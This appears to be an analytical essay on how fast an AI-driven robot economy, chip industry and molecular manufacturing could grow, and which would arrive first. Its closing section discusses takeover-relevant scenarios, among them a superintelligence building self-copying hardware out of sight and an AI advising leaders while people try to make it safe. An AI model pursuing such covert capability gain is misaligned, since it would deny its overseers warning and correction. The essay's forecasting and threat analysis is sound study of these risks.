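People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ of them at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses, so their number could grow a billionfold. The last column below uses the same formula to show when the number of robots would first double within a week, if the first doubling takes a year.

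| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after billionfold growth | Time until robots double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 7.6 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |

No robot could copy itself in 0.03 seconds. The formula gives this result because it includes no physical limit, so something other than the curve has to determine where the improvement stops. If the robots relied on solar power, energy would stop it well before it reached the second row's nine hours, since Binder's lightest conventional solar system takes at least nine days to double. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the related problem that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

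A billionfold extrapolation has some precedent. The cost of solar panels has followed an experience curve while total production grew more than a millionfold, and the cost of transistors has done so over an even larger increase. But these are among the most successful products in history, and many others stopped getting cheaper much sooner. The starting point also matters, because factories already use roughly five million industrial robots. Starting from that number leaves room for only 20-millionfold growth, which lengthens the first row's six days to about 13 days and the second row's nine hours to 32 hours.

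A reader commenting on the essay gave firewood as an example of an experience curve that went flat. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years while production grew enormously, until people mechanized logging. One of the essay's authors agreed that experience curves level off as a technology nears its limits, and that further progress requires research into a different approach. This is a serious problem for using the curves to forecast nanotechnology, because a company that makes a trillion humanoid robots will learn a great deal about motors and joints but may learn nothing about placing carbon atoms. The curves are therefore better evidence that robot factories would speed up than that molecular manufacturing would follow.

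### Do animals set a speed limit?

Davidson and Hadshar also look at how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they set bacteria aside as perhaps too simple to build complex machines and use animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. In ideal conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast self-copying machines could multiply.

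A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible doubling time, just as a cheetah's speed is not an upper bound on a robot's. One author accepted this and withdrew the term. The fruit fly figure might be too slow, because engineers could do better than evolution, or too fast, because a fruit fly can't rebuild an economy. So the analogy doesn't set a minimum or maximum doubling time. It shows that a complicated object of a certain size can copy itself in days, but not that an object able to make computers can.

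The comparison with flies and rats also leaves out part of the system, since they eat food that something else has grown. If a population doubles every few days, the farms that feed it must double as well. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison because it collects its own sunlight. In laboratory measurements, it doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days. But it has no stem and almost no roots, and it cannot make anything except more duckweed.

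Another reader proposed that engineered organisms might arrive before nanotechnology. A thousand fly-like creatures weighing a milligram each would double in number every two days. After 50 doublings, or 100 days, they would weigh as much as ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. They would then merge and reshape themselves, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, into large bodies that would build mines and factories.

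A defense of the idea in *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* calls it more robust than atomically precise manufacturing, because animals already exist. The animals would not need to think, since an AI could control them remotely. One of the essay's authors doubted that metamorphosis could combine millions of separate animals, and noted that large organisms generally reproduce more slowly than small ones. Another critic thought that anyone who understood biology well enough to do this would already have a superintelligence.

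Food is another obstacle, because the last doubling would add half a billion tonnes of flies in two days, while the world's farms harvest only about 55 million tonnes of crops in that time. Even if the plan worked, it would multiply labor rather than computers, because the new workers would still have to build chip factories. The author was still willing to count small-scale biotechnology as part of the third stage, and granted some chance that industry would skip the robot stage.

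### Computing hardware already doubles every nine months

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the total computing power sold had passed the equivalent of 15 million NVIDIA H100 processors by January 2026.

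Single sites have grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. Much of the difference comes from newer chips that do more computing per watt.

AI hardware is therefore already growing faster than the whole robot economy would at first. It can grow this fast because it is still a small part of the world economy and can take workers, electricity and factory space from other uses. A robot economy would have to double all of these together. Its main effect on computing might be to let the present growth continue after AI has taken most of what it can from the rest of the economy.

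Chip factories are the slowest part to expand. C.C. Wei, who heads the chipmaker TSMC, told analysts in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts." He was answering questions about Elon Musk's TeraFab project, which according to Focus Taiwan would make chips for cars, spacecraft and humanoid robots.

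A long construction time does not by itself prevent fast doubling. When a reader of the Forethought essay objected that mines take years to build, one of the authors replied that robots could double every year if each three-year round of construction added enough mines for eight times the output. In general, if capacity doubles in time T and a factory takes time L to start producing, builders have to plan now for

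2^(L/T)

times today's capacity. For chip factories that take three to five years and a doubling time of nine months, that is 16 to 100 times.

TSMC is not building on that scale. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists new factories due to begin volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. The company is also converting older production lines to newer chips. Better designs also supply some of the growth. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI processors it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI found that their total computing power doubled. Converting old lines can't go on indefinitely, so the long construction times will matter more as AI takes up a larger share of chip production.

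Robots might build the factories faster. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder cites as an example of current best practice. But a chip factory needs much more specialized equipment and a long adjustment period before most of its chips work. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suspects that complex products such as chips and robots could limit growth more than energy does, but finds them harder to analyze from first principles.

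### How soon would the first fabricator have to arrive?

A nanofactory that could copy itself in hours would easily outgrow chip factories, so the comparison depends mostly on how long the first fabricator takes to build. Phoenix estimates that going from one fabricator to a full-size factory would take at least 40 days. Starting with a gigawatt of power and using solar film to double the supply every ten days, a project could then power a hundred times the world's 2025 data-center computing within another month, if Drexler's processors worked as calculated. The table includes three months for both stages. Its last column shows how late the first fabricator could arrive with molecular manufacturing still beating the chip industry's present pace.

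| Increase in computing | Doubling every nine months | Doubling every year | Latest date for the first fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years from now |
| 100 times | 5 years | 6.6 years | 4.7 years from now |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 10 years | 7.2 years from now |

Human engineers would probably miss all three dates, since Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that a first assembler would take one to two decades. An AI that built one in two years would reach a hundredfold increase well before robots and chip factories did, even if the growth afterwards took a year instead of three months.

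The dates in the table may be too strict, because the chip industry probably can't keep up its present pace for that long. At today's efficiency, a hundredfold increase would need more electricity than the world now uses, and even Binder's robot economy would take years to supply it. More efficient chips would help, but a shortage of power would give molecular manufacturing more time to catch up.

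### Which comes first, the intelligence or the industry?

Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion to begin before an industrial explosion and to move faster. They think AI will automate thinking before physical work, because records of how people do office work are plentiful and software isn't slowed by physical constraints. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots. More chips and energy from the industrial explosion would then speed up AI progress again.

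They also argue that AI technology is improving faster than robotics, but one of their figures is weak. They say that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, while the efficiency of robots doubles every one to four years. A reader noticed that the chip data since 2008 fit a doubling time of four to five years, and one of the authors agreed. Their estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less still supports the argument.

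In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill keep the same three stages and call the last one atomically precise manufacturing. In this sequence, molecular manufacturing extends a takeoff that is already well under way, while in Yudkowsky's scenario it arrives about a week after a superintelligence learns to design proteins.

The two accounts assume very different AIs. One of the essay's authors said in the comments that the essay assumes plentiful AI labor at the level of the best humans but no stronger, and that its fastest machines would come after a long period of trial and error. A reader replied that a superintelligence might need only one laboratory and a few days to get nanotechnology started, in which case the robot stage would hardly matter. Another reader thought the superintelligence might first have to expand ordinary industry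 to get enough computing for simulations that could replace most experiments. The first reader answered that even crude molecular machines could try a billion different experiments at once in a beaker, so a shortage of computing would matter only if crude machines were very hard to design.

That condition may well hold, given how little anyone knows about designing a first fabricator. Molecular manufacturing would drive the takeoff itself only if software progress stalled when an AI could design a working fabricator but was still far less capable than it could become with more hardware. If progress stalled earlier, at about the level of the best humans, robots and chip factories would have to supply the extra computing, which would take years.

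The route also affects how much warning people would get. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* contrasts an AI that can build self-copying computing hardware in a closet with one that needs mines, factories and ships. If the AI were only slightly superhuman and had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three attempts at making it safe. They would still have to agree on how to use those attempts, possibly while the AI was advising their leaders.
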